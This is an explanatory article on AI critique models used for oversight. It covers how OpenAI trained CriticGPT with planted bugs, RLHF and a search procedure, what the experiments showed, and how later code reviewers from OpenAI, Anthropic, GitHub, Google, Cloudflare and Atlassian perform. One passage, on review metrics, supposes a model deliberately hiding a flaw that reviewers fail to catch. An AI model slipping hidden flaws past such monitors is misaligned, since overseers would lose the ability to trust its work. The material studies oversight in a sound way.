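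A rater may not need much skill to benefit from a critic, even one that explains only some of what it detects. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but 95.3% of its verdicts on critiques matched those of the much stronger GPT-5.4. The comparison assumes GPT-5.4's verdicts are correct, and agreement can be high simply because most critiques deserve the same verdict. Still, the result fits the assumption behind the 2022 experiment that people can often recognise a flaw they would not have found alone.

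## How was CriticGPT trained, and how much did it help?

Saunders and colleagues had tested critiques on summaries that people could evaluate in about ten minutes. McAleese and colleagues gave CriticGPT a harder task, critiquing Python programs from ChatGPT's training data, and trained it with RLHF instead of imitation. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than paid reviewers of the same code, and people who used it wrote more thorough critiques. It also reported many bugs that did not exist. An early version did not significantly help raters pick the correct program in the one experiment that measured this.

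OpenAI's researchers chose code partly because people can agree more easily on whether a program has a bug than on whether a conversation went well. OpenAI also planned to build an AI assistant for alignment research, and that research would probably involve a lot of programming.

### Planting bugs

The researchers took ChatGPT answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. Raters then inserted subtle bugs into many of these programs and wrote a description of each bug, as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.

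A critic also had to miss each bug at least once in three attempts. This rule screened out many bugs that the critic almost always caught and kept most of those that it caught only sometimes. A bug that the critic catches 90% of the time has a 27% chance of meeting the rule, and one that it catches half the time has an 88% chance. The researchers did not enforce the rule strictly. They updated the critic twice during the months of data collection, so raters tested many bugs against ChatGPT and many others against an early CriticGPT.

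McAleese and colleagues write that the large majority of their training data came from altered programs. Their token counts (a token is a word or part of one) suggest a smaller majority, since dividing the total lengths by the average lengths gives roughly 7,300 altered programs and 5,700 unaltered ones.

The researchers trained separate classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, as a check for obvious signs of tampering. Small models had trouble with this, so the edits probably left no obvious signs. Larger models did better, perhaps because they understood the bugs, but they may also have picked up on subtler signs.

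### Ranking critiques

After planting a bug, each rater compared four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one that was the rater's own description of the bug. The form did not show who had written each critique, but raters probably recognised their own, and they usually scored it higher than an independent rater did. They still occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful than their own.

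Raters scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- Does it point out the planted bug?
- Does it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Does it contain a nitpick?
- Does it contain a fake problem, meaning a hallucinated bug?
- How concise is it?
- How good is it overall, compared with the others?

The raters also explained their scores in writing, and more experienced raters checked a random sample of the work. The researchers used only the overall score for training, and used the other answers to find out what kind of critic they had produced.

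Planted bugs make this ranking easier. If four critiques of an unaltered program each report a different problem with an unfamiliar library, the rater has to investigate all four claims and still may not know whether all four critiques missed something worse. A well-written critique could then be ranked first because of its style. A rater who has just planted a bug fully understands at least one serious problem and can immediately see which critiques mention it. Planting a bug also ensures that there is a serious problem to find, since many ordinary answers have none.

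The researchers' measurements support this reasoning. Two raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code was an ordinary low-rated ChatGPT answer. They agreed considerably more often when the code had a planted bug and they could read its description. Among the separate questions, they agreed most on whether a critique mentioned the known bug.

Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect that noisier rankings produced a worse reward model. GPT-4 replaced the human evaluators in this comparison, so the size of the difference is less certain than in the main results.

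The drawback of planted bugs is that they differ from the natural bugs that ChatGPT produces on its own. In the study, the planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find. A critic trained mostly on planted bugs learns to look for what people plant, and CriticGPT did learn to leave out many types of error that were rarer among planted bugs. The researchers suggested training models to plant the bugs, which might produce more natural mistakes.

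### From rankings to a critic

OpenAI then trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, as it had for InstructGPT. The model's training data included all the comparisons of critiques and as much of ChatGPT's ordinary comparison data as the computing budget allowed.

The researchers then trained CriticGPT against this reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the model. PPO makes responses more likely if they score better than expected and less likely if they score worse.

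PPO uses an additional model to predict the reward, and the advantage, A, measures how far the actual result exceeds the prediction. Reinforcement learning researchers also call this model a critic, but it doesn't write critiques.

The scores describe text that the old version of the model wrote, so they become a poor guide if the model changes too much at once. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) therefore proposed maximising a quantity that stops growing after a certain amount of change:

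min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

The ratio ρ is the probability the updated model gives a piece of text, divided by the probability the old model gave it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number the researchers choose.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old critic had a 10% chance of writing "symlinks" at a certain point in a comment. It wrote the word, and the advantage was 2. If training raises the probability to 12%, ρ is 1.2 and the quantity is 2.4. At 15%, the first term is 3, but the clipped term is still 2.4, and the formula takes the smaller of the two. Raising the probability above 12% therefore doesn't increase the quantity until the critic has written new critiques and received new scores. If the advantage had been negative, lowering the probability below 8% wouldn't have increased the quantity.

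RLHF usually adds a second restraint, which Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: the reward shrinks as the new model drifts from a frozen copy of the original. This makes it harder for the new model to get high scores by writing strange text that the reward model overrates.

At this stage, every prompt asked CriticGPT for a critique. The training made it more cautious than the ChatGPT of the time, which the researchers prompted to write critiques as a baseline. CriticGPT made fewer false claims, but its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's, probably in part because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with much more data and computing power. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than another version of ChatGPT that the researchers trained on a scale closer to CriticGPT's.

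### Searching for a longer critique

To make the cautious critic more thorough, the researchers added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS). It does not change the model. A critique consists of quotations from the code, each followed by a comment, and FSBS makes the critic add another quotation even where it would have stopped:

1. The procedure writes the symbol that opens a quotation, and the critic completes the critique in four different ways.
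2. The reward model scores the new versions, and the procedure keeps the best two.
3. The procedure deletes the marker that ends each of these two critiques, along with any last paragraph that quotes no code, such as a closing remark. It then opens another quotation, and the critic continues each critique in four ways.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the critic has completed four rounds.

The first round produces four candidates. Each of the other three produces eight, because the critic continues two critiques in four ways. The total is 4 × [2 × (4 − 1) + 1] = 28. From these 28 candidates, FSBS chooses the one with the highest value of

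reward model score + length modifier × number of quotations.

The length modifier sets how much an additional comment is worth. With made-up scores for two candidates, a change in the modifier reverses the choice:

| Candidate | Quotations | Reward model score | Total with a modifier of 0.1 | Total with a modifier of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short critique | 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Long critique | 5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

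A low modifier favours precision, because a long critique is chosen only if the reward model scores it nearly as high as a short one. A high modifier favours recall but allows more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. The researchers tried four settings, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five quotations. Unless they say otherwise, they use "CriticGPT" to mean the version that averages four.

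The search also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they never became as precise as CriticGPT's. The training therefore added precision that search alone could not.

McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for RLHF. Finding out would have meant collecting ratings and training a separate model at each setting, which was too expensive. In 2025, Trębacz and colleagues argued that the right balance between catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms depends on the use. False alarms are acceptable in an automated check during training, where the main goal is to catch as many mistakes as possible, but people soon stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. CriticGPT falls between these cases because its critiques were meant for training, but people had to read them.

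### Results on natural bugs

The natural bugs in the evaluation came from ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had scored low, noting a clear problem. For comparison, people from OpenAI's ChatGPT rater pool wrote critiques of the same code. They reported a median of five years' Python experience and took about fifty minutes per critique. They could run the code and consult reference manuals.

Other raters then compared the critiques without being told who had written them, but with a description of the known bug in front of them:

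| Comparison on natural bugs | How often raters preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |

These percentages are preference rates, with a tie counted as half a win. They do not measure how many bugs anyone found or how often a critique was correct. A rate of 50% would mean that raters had no preference, so all three results are moderate advantages. The 95% intervals that most studies report would be nearly twice as wide as these, but all three would still lie above 50%.

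OpenAI began its announcement by saying that people with help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure, from the last row of the table, is how often another rater preferred the assisted person's critique. That is a weaker result than showing that the assisted person judged the code more accurately.

The choice of bugs probably favoured the human reviewers. People had already noticed every natural bug in this set, so the comparison cannot measure how well CriticGPT finds the mistakes that raters overlook, which matter most for RLHF.

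CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT came partly from making fewer useless comments. According to OpenAI, it produced fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems less often.

### Results on planted bugs

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of code with planted bugs to human ones more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ChatGPT caught many more of these bugs than the human reviewers did.

McAleese and colleagues read some of the human critiques to find out why. The main reason was that people made fewer comments, followed by gaps in their knowledge, such as of a particular Python library, and then the difficulty of the bugs. If fewer comments explain most of the difference, better pay or clearer instructions might have reduced it. The researchers thought some people could surely outperform the models. But the reviewers were typical of the people whose ratings trained ChatGPT, so they are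 a reasonable comparison for a tool meant to improve those ratings.

CriticGPT also had an advantage in this test, because its training had focused on bugs planted in the same way. The results on natural bugs are therefore a better guide to how it would perform on ChatGPT's own mistakes.

The same caution applies to the paper's estimate of how much extra pretraining would match the effect of critique training. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and it uses the most compute. The researchers trained critics of many sizes, from about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute up to the full amount. Larger models and models with critique training missed fewer planted bugs. By extending the trend for ChatGPT, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT run without the search.

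The factor of 30, which makes critique training look very efficient, depends on a simple extrapolation beyond the largest model tested and applies only to planted bugs. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search was sometimes less comprehensive than ChatGPT, so the same efficiency can't be assumed there.

### People and critics together

In the team condition, raters opened a form that already contained CriticGPT's critique, which they could change. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited the wording or added comments.

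These teams wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, and they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. Their critiques contained fewer hallucinated bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone. The person therefore mainly filtered out false objections, which is part of what a defender would do in a debate.

On natural bugs, the human-CriticGPT teams had a better combination of comprehensiveness and accuracy than CriticGPT alone at any of its four length modifier settings. This is the best evidence in the study for keeping a person involved.

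Adding a person to CriticGPT shows less benefit in the overall preference rates. Raters preferred the critiques of human-CriticGPT teams to those of unassisted people 60.4% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to those of unassisted people 62.8% of the time. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign here that raters preferred the teams' critiques to CriticGPT's.

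Raters who started from CriticGPT's critique reported more of the serious problems than unassisted people did, but also more false ones. Whether this improves a rating depends on how much weight the rater gives each comment when scoring the code, which the form did not measure.

### Answers that a rater had called flawless

To look for mistakes that people had missed, the researchers also ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code, so they differed from what CriticGPT had been trained to criticise.

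People reviewed an answer only if CriticGPT reported a problem with it. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low scores to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

The two percentages seem to refer to different groups of answers. The 24% applies to answers the critic had flagged, while McAleese and colleagues describe the 6% as applying to "flawless" answers in general. Suppose the critic flags 200 of 1,000 "flawless" answers. Reviewers would find 48 serious problems in the flagged answers, compared with 60 if they rechecked all 1,000 without critiques. They would find fewer problems with the critic, but they would review only a fifth as many answers. If the critic flagged 500 answers, reviewers would find 120 problems.

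The experiment therefore shows most clearly that a critic can point people to answers worth rechecking. The researchers found further evidence when they used the reward model to decide which answers people should review first. Critiques that the reward model scored highly were more likely to have found a real problem and less likely to contain a hallucinated one.

Some of the difference between 24% and 6% may also come from persuasion. The second raters in the check judged each answer without suggestions, while the reviewers had just read an argument against it. Nobody knew in advance which answers were flawed, so the experiment cannot separate real errors that reviewers recognised from false ones they believed. OpenAI acknowledged that raters sometimes make mistakes after seeing a hallucination.

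In the other 76% of reviewed cases, the critique did not lead to a substantially lower rating. Some of those critiques may have raised a valid minor point, but each took a person time to review.

### The test that found no benefit

Most of the CriticGPT experiments measured the quality of critiques. To measure whether raters chose the better answer, the researchers used programming competition problems, where automatic tests show whether a solution is correct.

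ChatGPT rarely solved the hardest problems, so the researchers generated many attempts until they had pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. A critic wrote one critique of each. Raters then had 20 minutes to decide which solution was correct, and they could not run the code.

Raters became less accurate as the problems became harder. They were slightly more accurate with critiques, but the difference could be due to chance. Saunders and colleagues had also failed to show that a model's critiques helped raters choose the better of two summaries. The case for using critiques in RLHF depends on critiques making raters more accurate, which neither study established.

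McAleese and colleagues suspected that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had used far more computing power to find the solutions than to criticise them. They tested an early critic the size of GPT-4, with one critique per solution and no search, so the final CriticGPT might have done better. The raters also worked under tighter conditions than in the main experiments, where they could run code and typically spent about fifty minutes on a critique.

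False alarms are especially harmful in this test. One of the two solutions is correct, so any serious bug that the critic reports in it is hallucinated. A rater who sees a serious bug reported in each solution has to work out which report is true, and that may be no easier than comparing the solutions without help.

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later showed that critiques of competition code can contain useful information. A model solved 7.88% of problems on its first attempt and 11.76% after revising its solutions in response to a trained critic. Three rounds of critique and revision raised this to 15.15%. But a model did the revising, and automatic tests judged the results. A model revising its code can sometimes benefit from a vague or partly wrong comment, while a person choosing between two solutions needs to know which critique to believe.

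Models have also become much better at these problems. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. The best human contestant scored 498.27.

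The 2024 result is therefore about a much weaker generation of models. A model that can solve a problem should usually be better at finding the mistake in a wrong solution. But its own wrong solutions may also be harder for people to recognise, so the contest scores do not show whether its critiques would help a rater. McAleese and colleagues expected this kind of test to become more useful as models improved.

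### Hallucinated bugs

CriticGPT hallucinated fewer bugs than ChatGPT but many more than human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues described the rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs as "still quite high".

Their examples show how hard it can be to recognise a false comment. A participant in the study by Perry and colleagues wrote a Python program that encrypts and decrypts messages. CriticGPT warned that the program ignores the authentication tag, a short code that shows whether anyone has altered an encrypted message. The warning is correct, because the program throws the tag away.

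CriticGPT also flagged the name under which the program imports its encryption library, pycryptodome. According to the critique, the preferred name is "Cryptodome", not "Crypto". The researchers say that at least one comment in this critique is hallucinated but do not say which, and this is the more likely one. The standard pycryptodome package uses the name "Crypto", while "Cryptodome" belongs to a separate version of the package. But the comment is hard to dismiss because it also mentions a real danger, a clash with an older, insecure library that also uses the name "Crypto". A rater who did not know these libraries would have to look them up to judge the comment.

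Even OpenAI's best-known example looks less impressive in full. The announcement shows only CriticGPT's correct comment on `startswith()`, but the complete critique in the paper includes others. In one, CriticGPT objects that the program opens files only for reading, although the task never asked for anything else, and warns against opening files "without a specific mode" when the code specifies one. McAleese and colleagues say the critique overstates the severity of these other issues. A rater would have had to sort through them to find the comment that mattered.

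### Short programs and an untested step

The programs in these experiments were short. Those with planted bugs averaged about 400 tokens, and 95% had no more than about 700, which is usually a few dozen lines of code. CriticGPT saw a single block of code and could not open other files. McAleese and colleagues said this setup resembled how people used ChatGPT in 2024 but not how AI agents would work in the future.

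A related limit is that each comment in a critique belongs to one quoted passage, but some bugs have no single location. For example, one function might return a distance in metres while a function in another file treats it as feet. Each function could look correct by itself, so a useful critique would have to explain how they conflict. The researchers did not test bugs of this kind. OpenAI added that some tasks may be so complex that even an expert with help from a model cannot evaluate them correctly.

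The researchers also did not test whether ratings made with critiques would produce a better ChatGPT. They noted that few long-term studies had tracked both the productivity of assisted raters and the quality of the final model.

Outside researchers could not easily fill this gap because OpenAI did not release the programs, which came from the data used to train the production version of ChatGPT.

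## Did critique models reach production?

Critique models are now in everyday use. In June 2024, OpenAI said it was starting to bring models like CriticGPT into its raters' work, but it does not appear to have confirmed since then that raters came to rely on them. The best-documented critic in use at OpenAI is a successor to CriticGPT that reviews code in Codex, the company's programming agent. It is widely deployed, but it helps programmers instead of raters. Anthropic, GitHub, Cloudflare, Atlassian and Google have built similar tools.

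### What became of CriticGPT

When it announced CriticGPT, OpenAI wrote that it was "beginning the work to integrate CriticGPT‑like models into our RLHF labeling pipeline". It also planned to scale the research up and put it into practice. These were statements of intent, and "CriticGPT-like models" could include later critique models. Companies rarely publish details of how they collect ratings, so OpenAI's later silence is weak evidence about whether it put such models into production.

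In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice", because OpenAI had designed it for simpler tasks. They were discussing tools that check changes to large programs, so the remark may not apply to the raters' work. A critic could be of little use to OpenAI's engineers and still help a rater with a few dozen lines of Python. But the remark makes it very unlikely that CriticGPT itself ever became a working code reviewer.

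Maja Trębacz co-wrote the 2024 announcement of CriticGPT and is the first author of the 2025 account of the Codex reviewer. Sam Arnesen, the second author of the 2025 account, appears to be the same researcher who earlier studied how to train models to debate. In a talk on the reviewer, Trębacz presented it as scalable oversight in practice. She added that programmers' responses could provide training signals for recursive reward modelling, the scheme that OpenAI originally said CriticGPT belonged to.

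### The Codex reviewer

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which lists the lines they want to add and remove. Colleagues check the change before it becomes part of the program. The Codex reviewer reads the pull request and comments on problems. The same underlying model also writes code, but OpenAI trained it to review as a separate task.

Unlike CriticGPT, the Codex reviewer can reason at length before it comments, open any file in the project and run code. According to Trębacz and colleagues, most earlier attempts at automated review gave the model only the changed lines, sometimes with a little surrounding code. This was fast, but the model often missed how a change would affect the rest of the program.

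In the earlier example of two functions with mismatched units (metres and feet), a critic with access to the repository could search for every use of the first function and find the mismatch. A critic that can run code could also test the "/safedir" function, whereas CriticGPT left that test to the rater.

Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the repository and run code. This access improved both precision and recall, whereas CriticGPT's length modifier could only raise one by lowering the other. Training the model specifically for review improved the results further.

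They also hired experienced software engineers to assess comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Given only the changed lines and a default prompt, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. The version of GPT-5-Codex trained for review made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments. These judgements are uncertain. Trębacz said even experienced engineers found it very hard to assess comments on code they did not maintain.

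Another experiment tested how much computation a review needs. Researchers took problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and checked how many the new reviewer found under different limits on its reasoning. The new reviewer found a large share of the serious problems using a small fraction of the tokens spent on writing the code. More reasoning mainly reduced false alarms. The test counted only known problems, so it could not show whether more reasoning uncovered new ones.

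A reviewer can't detect some mistakes even with the whole repository, because only the programmers have the relevant knowledge. In July 2026, OpenAI therefore let teams write their own review rules in a file called AGENTS.md. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes a one-line change that renames a notification from "rawResponseItem/completed" to "rawResponseItem/done". The code still compiles, but other programs listening for the old name stop receiving the notification. The review rule for this case requires the reviewer to protect such names.

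In OpenAI's own test, reviewers with such rules reported 98% of the rule violations they were supposed to find, compared with 58.3% for the baseline. This gain was on violations that the rules specifically describe, so it does not mean that the reviewers became equally good at finding ordinary bugs. Srikanth still describes Codex as an additional reviewer, and whether a change can go ahead depends on tests and required human approvals.

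### Which comments are worth making?

Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make a comment only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. They express this as a quantity to maximise:

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it is wrong. C(saved) is the loss that a correct comment prevents, such as the hours needed to repair a failure later. C(verification) is the effort the programmer spends checking the comment, whether it is right or wrong. C(false alarm) is the further damage a wrong comment does.

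Here are invented figures for two comments that are equally likely to be right:

| | A change may lock users out of their accounts | An error message may be confusing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the comment is correct | 60% | 60% |
| Time saved if correct | 300 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time needed to check it | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Damage from a false alarm | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
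| Expected value | 0.6 × 300 − 10 − 0.4 × 20 = 162 minutes | 0.6 × 20 − 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −6 minutes |

The reviewer should report the first problem and leave out the second. Since the two probabilities add up to one, the formula also gives a minimum probability for a comment to be worthwhile:

P(correct) > (C(verification) + C(false alarm)) / (C(saved) + C(false alarm))

With these figures, the minimum is 75% for the error message but only about 9% for the locked accounts. Under the formula, even a rather unlikely bug is worth reporting if it is serious and false alarms do little harm, so the formula does not by itself favour precision.

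OpenAI prefers precision because it considers false alarms so harmful. If programmers stop using a noisy reviewer, they also lose its correct comments. Suppose this raises the damage from each false alarm to 500 minutes. The comment about locked accounts now has an expected value of 0.6 × 300 − 10 − 0.4 × 500 = −30 minutes, and the reviewer should make it only if it is at least 64% likely to be right. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a modest loss of recall for this reason.

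Nobody knows these costs exactly, and even the time it takes to check a comment is hard to predict. Trębacz recalled that she at first thought comments on her own code were wrong, but after investigating for an hour found that Codex was right. Someone who gave up after ten minutes would have counted such a comment as a false alarm.

The right balance also varies between projects. A correct comment about a spelling mistake in a personal research notebook can have negative value. Teams can therefore instruct the reviewer to report only the most certain and critical problems, or as many as it can find.

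### What OpenAI's figures measure

Trębacz's team first tried the reviewer on the team's own code, then extended it to the rest of OpenAI and to outside users. When GPT-5-Codex came out in September 2025, the reviewer covered most of OpenAI's pull requests and flagged hundreds of problems a day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5 Codex Update*. In October it was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. By December it was reviewing every pull request inside OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues reported that authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments and that more than 80% of reactions to them were positive.

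These numbers show that the reviewer is in everyday use and that programmers often find its comments worth acting on. The 52.7% is a rough measure of precision, because an author may make a harmless change just to settle a comment or ignore a correct comment about a minor problem. The share of positive reactions covers only comments that someone reacted to, and those may not be typical.

None of the figures measures recall, the share of real bugs that the reviewer catches. If authors act on 53 of its 100 comments, the rate is 53% whether it missed five serious bugs or five hundred. For safety, the missed bugs matter most, particularly if a model has hidden a flaw on purpose. Such flaws are probably rare in ordinary pull requests, so a high rate of useful comments is weak evidence of how well the reviewer would catch them. Trębacz warned in her talk that relying on practical metrics could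 favour what is easy to measure over the worst cases.

Trębacz and colleagues also report seeing fewer cases where code needed a bug fix after passing review. This is closer to what matters, because it concerns bugs that review missed. But they give no numbers and no comparison group, so other changes at OpenAI might explain the improvement. They also credit the reviewer with preventing several critical failures and problems that would have blocked a product launch.

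More bugs can also get through as the amount of code grows, even if the reviewer catches the same share of them. Srikanth reported in July 2026 that the weekly number of pull requests at OpenAI had more than doubled since the fourth quarter. If one change in 100 contains a serious bug and the reviewer catches 60% of these bugs, it would miss 40 bugs in 10,000 changes and 80 in 20,000.

People may not be keeping up with the extra code. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Faros sells products in this market, and Osmani advises reading its figures with that in mind.

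### Anthropic, GitHub and Google

Anthropic introduced a code reviewer for its programming agent Claude Code in March 2026, initially as a research preview for business customers. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, check the reported bugs to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. Checking the reports is part of what a defender would do in a debate, but no agent has an incentive to defend the code, and the programmer sees only the findings that remain after the check.

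Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company runs the reviewer on nearly all its own pull requests. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Among those that changed more than 1,000 lines, 84% received findings, with an average of 7.5 problems each. Among those under 50 lines, 31% received findings, with an average of 0.5 problems.

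In one case, a single changed line would have broken the login system of a live service. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have noticed it. Critiques help most with bugs like this one, which are easy to overlook but obvious once someone points them out.

Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, while programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's reviewer. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because engineers can ignore a finding without marking it as incorrect. The same reviewer could achieve both results if engineers did this with almost half its comments.

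A review took about 20 minutes on average and usually cost between $15 and $25. InfoQ (2026) reported that some programmers doubted this would be practical for teams with many pull requests.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, has reported the largest number of AI code reviews. Its *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and that more than 12,000 organisations run it on every pull request. It comments in 71% of its reviews. GitHub originally aimed for thoroughness but concluded, much as OpenAI did, that programmers preferred fewer, more useful comments.

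Review counts can include reviews that programmers did not choose to request. In July 2026, GitHub released Code Quality, a tool that automatically requested a Copilot review of pull requests when a team switched it on. GitHub removed this setting in August, after users objected that adding a reviewer should be up to them (GitHub, 2026). The total of 60 million predates the setting, but it includes other automatic reviews, which programmers may never read.

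In August 2025, Google added a critic to Jules, its agent that wrote code independently, to examine the code before the user saw it. Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025) explain in *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally* that the critic reported flaws to Jules instead of correcting them itself. Jules then revised the code, and the two could repeat this until the critic found no more flaws.

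Google called this adversarial review, but unlike in debate, no person judged whether the critic's objections were right. Jules responded to them by changing the code, so if the critic reported a hallucinated bug, Jules might have changed correct code. The user could still review the final version but might not know what the critic had objected to.

In January 2026, Google added a second critic to Jules to check plans that would be approved automatically, before Jules wrote any code. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that this critic reduced task failure rates by 9.5%. If that is a relative reduction, a failure rate of 20% would have fallen to about 18%.

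Hale (2026), in *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent*, reported Jules's closure in November 2026, less than two years after its launch. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *推出不到两年，谷歌关闭AI编程智能体Jules*, reproduced a statement in which the Jules team said it was phasing Jules out and bringing what it had learned into Google's programming platform Antigravity. The statement does not mention the critic.

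Google also scheduled the consumer version of its pull-request reviewer, Gemini Code Assist for GitHub, to shut down on 17 July 2026 (McNeal, 2026, *Google is already killing off this helpful Gemini-powered tool*). Companies close products for many reasons, so these decisions do not show that the critics worked badly.

A Google team has also built an open-source AI code reviewer to help the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, catch bugs. *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (Gushchin and Brewer, November 2026) describes the reviewer.

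### A month of reviews at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, built a code reviewer from other companies' models and has published unusually detailed figures on it. Its engineers first gave a model the changed lines of code and asked it to find bugs. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), this produced vague suggestions, hallucinated syntax errors and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it.

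The system they built instead uses up to seven specialised critics, covering areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating model combines their findings, removes duplicates and drops nitpicks and likely false alarms. It can read the code to check uncertain findings.

Cloudflare found it particularly valuable to tell the critics what to ignore. Its security critic checks for ways to reach off-limits files but skips theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. It can be difficult to decide which risks are theoretical. For example, one flaw in the "/safedir" function matters only if a directory with a similar name exists.

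Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests (pull requests). Half the reviews finished within 3 minutes and 39 seconds, and the average cost was $1.19, far below Anthropic's figure. The system reported about 1.2 findings per review.

Unlike the reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic, Cloudflare's reviewer can approve or block a change. An engineer can override it by writing "break glass" in a comment. Engineers did this 288 times, or in 0.6% of merge requests. This suggests that they rarely felt the need to override the system, but it is not an error rate, because most changes were probably never blocked and an engineer may find it easier to satisfy a mistaken objection than to override it. Cloudflare does not report what share of the findings were correct.

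A programmer can also answer the critics, which makes this system more like debate than the others. If the programmer replies "I disagree", the coordinating model reads the explanation and either withdraws the finding or argues back. However, no independent judge reads the exchange, and the programmer can end it by replying "won't fix".

Cloudflare says its critics often struggle with a system's overall design, effects on other systems, and subtle bugs that depend on the timing of events, so it does not regard them as a replacement for human review.

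### A year of reviews at Atlassian

*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes the software company Atlassian's year-long deployment of an AI code reviewer, which produced over 54,000 comments in more than 1,900 repositories. Atlassian compared the reviewer's comments with those of its engineers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the comments, and a smaller OpenAI model checked whether they fitted the code. A third model then removed those that programmers were unlikely to act on.

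In mid-July 2025, programmers changed the relevant code after 38.7% of the AI reviewer's comments and 44.45% of the human ones, so the AI came fairly close to human colleagues by this measure. The comparison somewhat favors the AI, because the researchers had trained its last filter on past comments and whether each had led to a change. The filter selected comments for the same outcome the study measured, and nobody filtered the human comments this way.

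The researchers also compared about 43,000 pull requests that received AI comments with a similar number that did not:

| Measure | With AI comments | Without AI comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from opening a pull request to completing it | 14.35 hours | 20.73 hours | −31% |
| Average number of human comments | 2.87 | 4.45 | −36% |

Atlassian did not assign pull requests to these groups at random. The AI reviewer may have commented more often on certain kinds of change, and those changes may have moved faster anyway. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues therefore also compared the 52 weeks before the tool became widely available with the 24 weeks after. Completion times and human comments both fell significantly. This makes it more plausible that the tool was responsible, but other changes at Atlassian around the same time could have contributed.

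Tantithamthavorn and colleagues interpret the drop in human comments as a lighter workload for reviewers. That would be good news if the AI reviewer had already raised the points people would have made, but in a separate test on older code, only 7% of pull requests received an AI comment that closely matched a human one in location and meaning. If the same is true of new code, the AI comments did not simply replace the missing human ones. People may have left out minor remarks, or they may have read the code less carefully because the AI had already reviewed it.

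The study does not show which of these happened because the researchers did not count the bugs that remained after review. Some programmers praised the tool for catching errors that would have broken their software, including a typo. Others complained that it misunderstood the code, in one case apparently mistaking JavaScript for another language, PHP. The researchers had asked for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each comment, but programmers rarely clicked either.

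## Are critiques used to train models without human raters?

Yes, at least two developers, the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek, describe doing this in their technical reports. Moonshot had its model Kimi K2 rank its own answers to requests that have no checkable answer. DeepSeek trained a model to write mathematical proofs by rewarding it with a critic's scores, and used a second model to catch cases where the critic reported flaws that did not exist. In both cases, people supplied examples and rules in advance, and models then scored the individual answers.

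### From a comment to a reward

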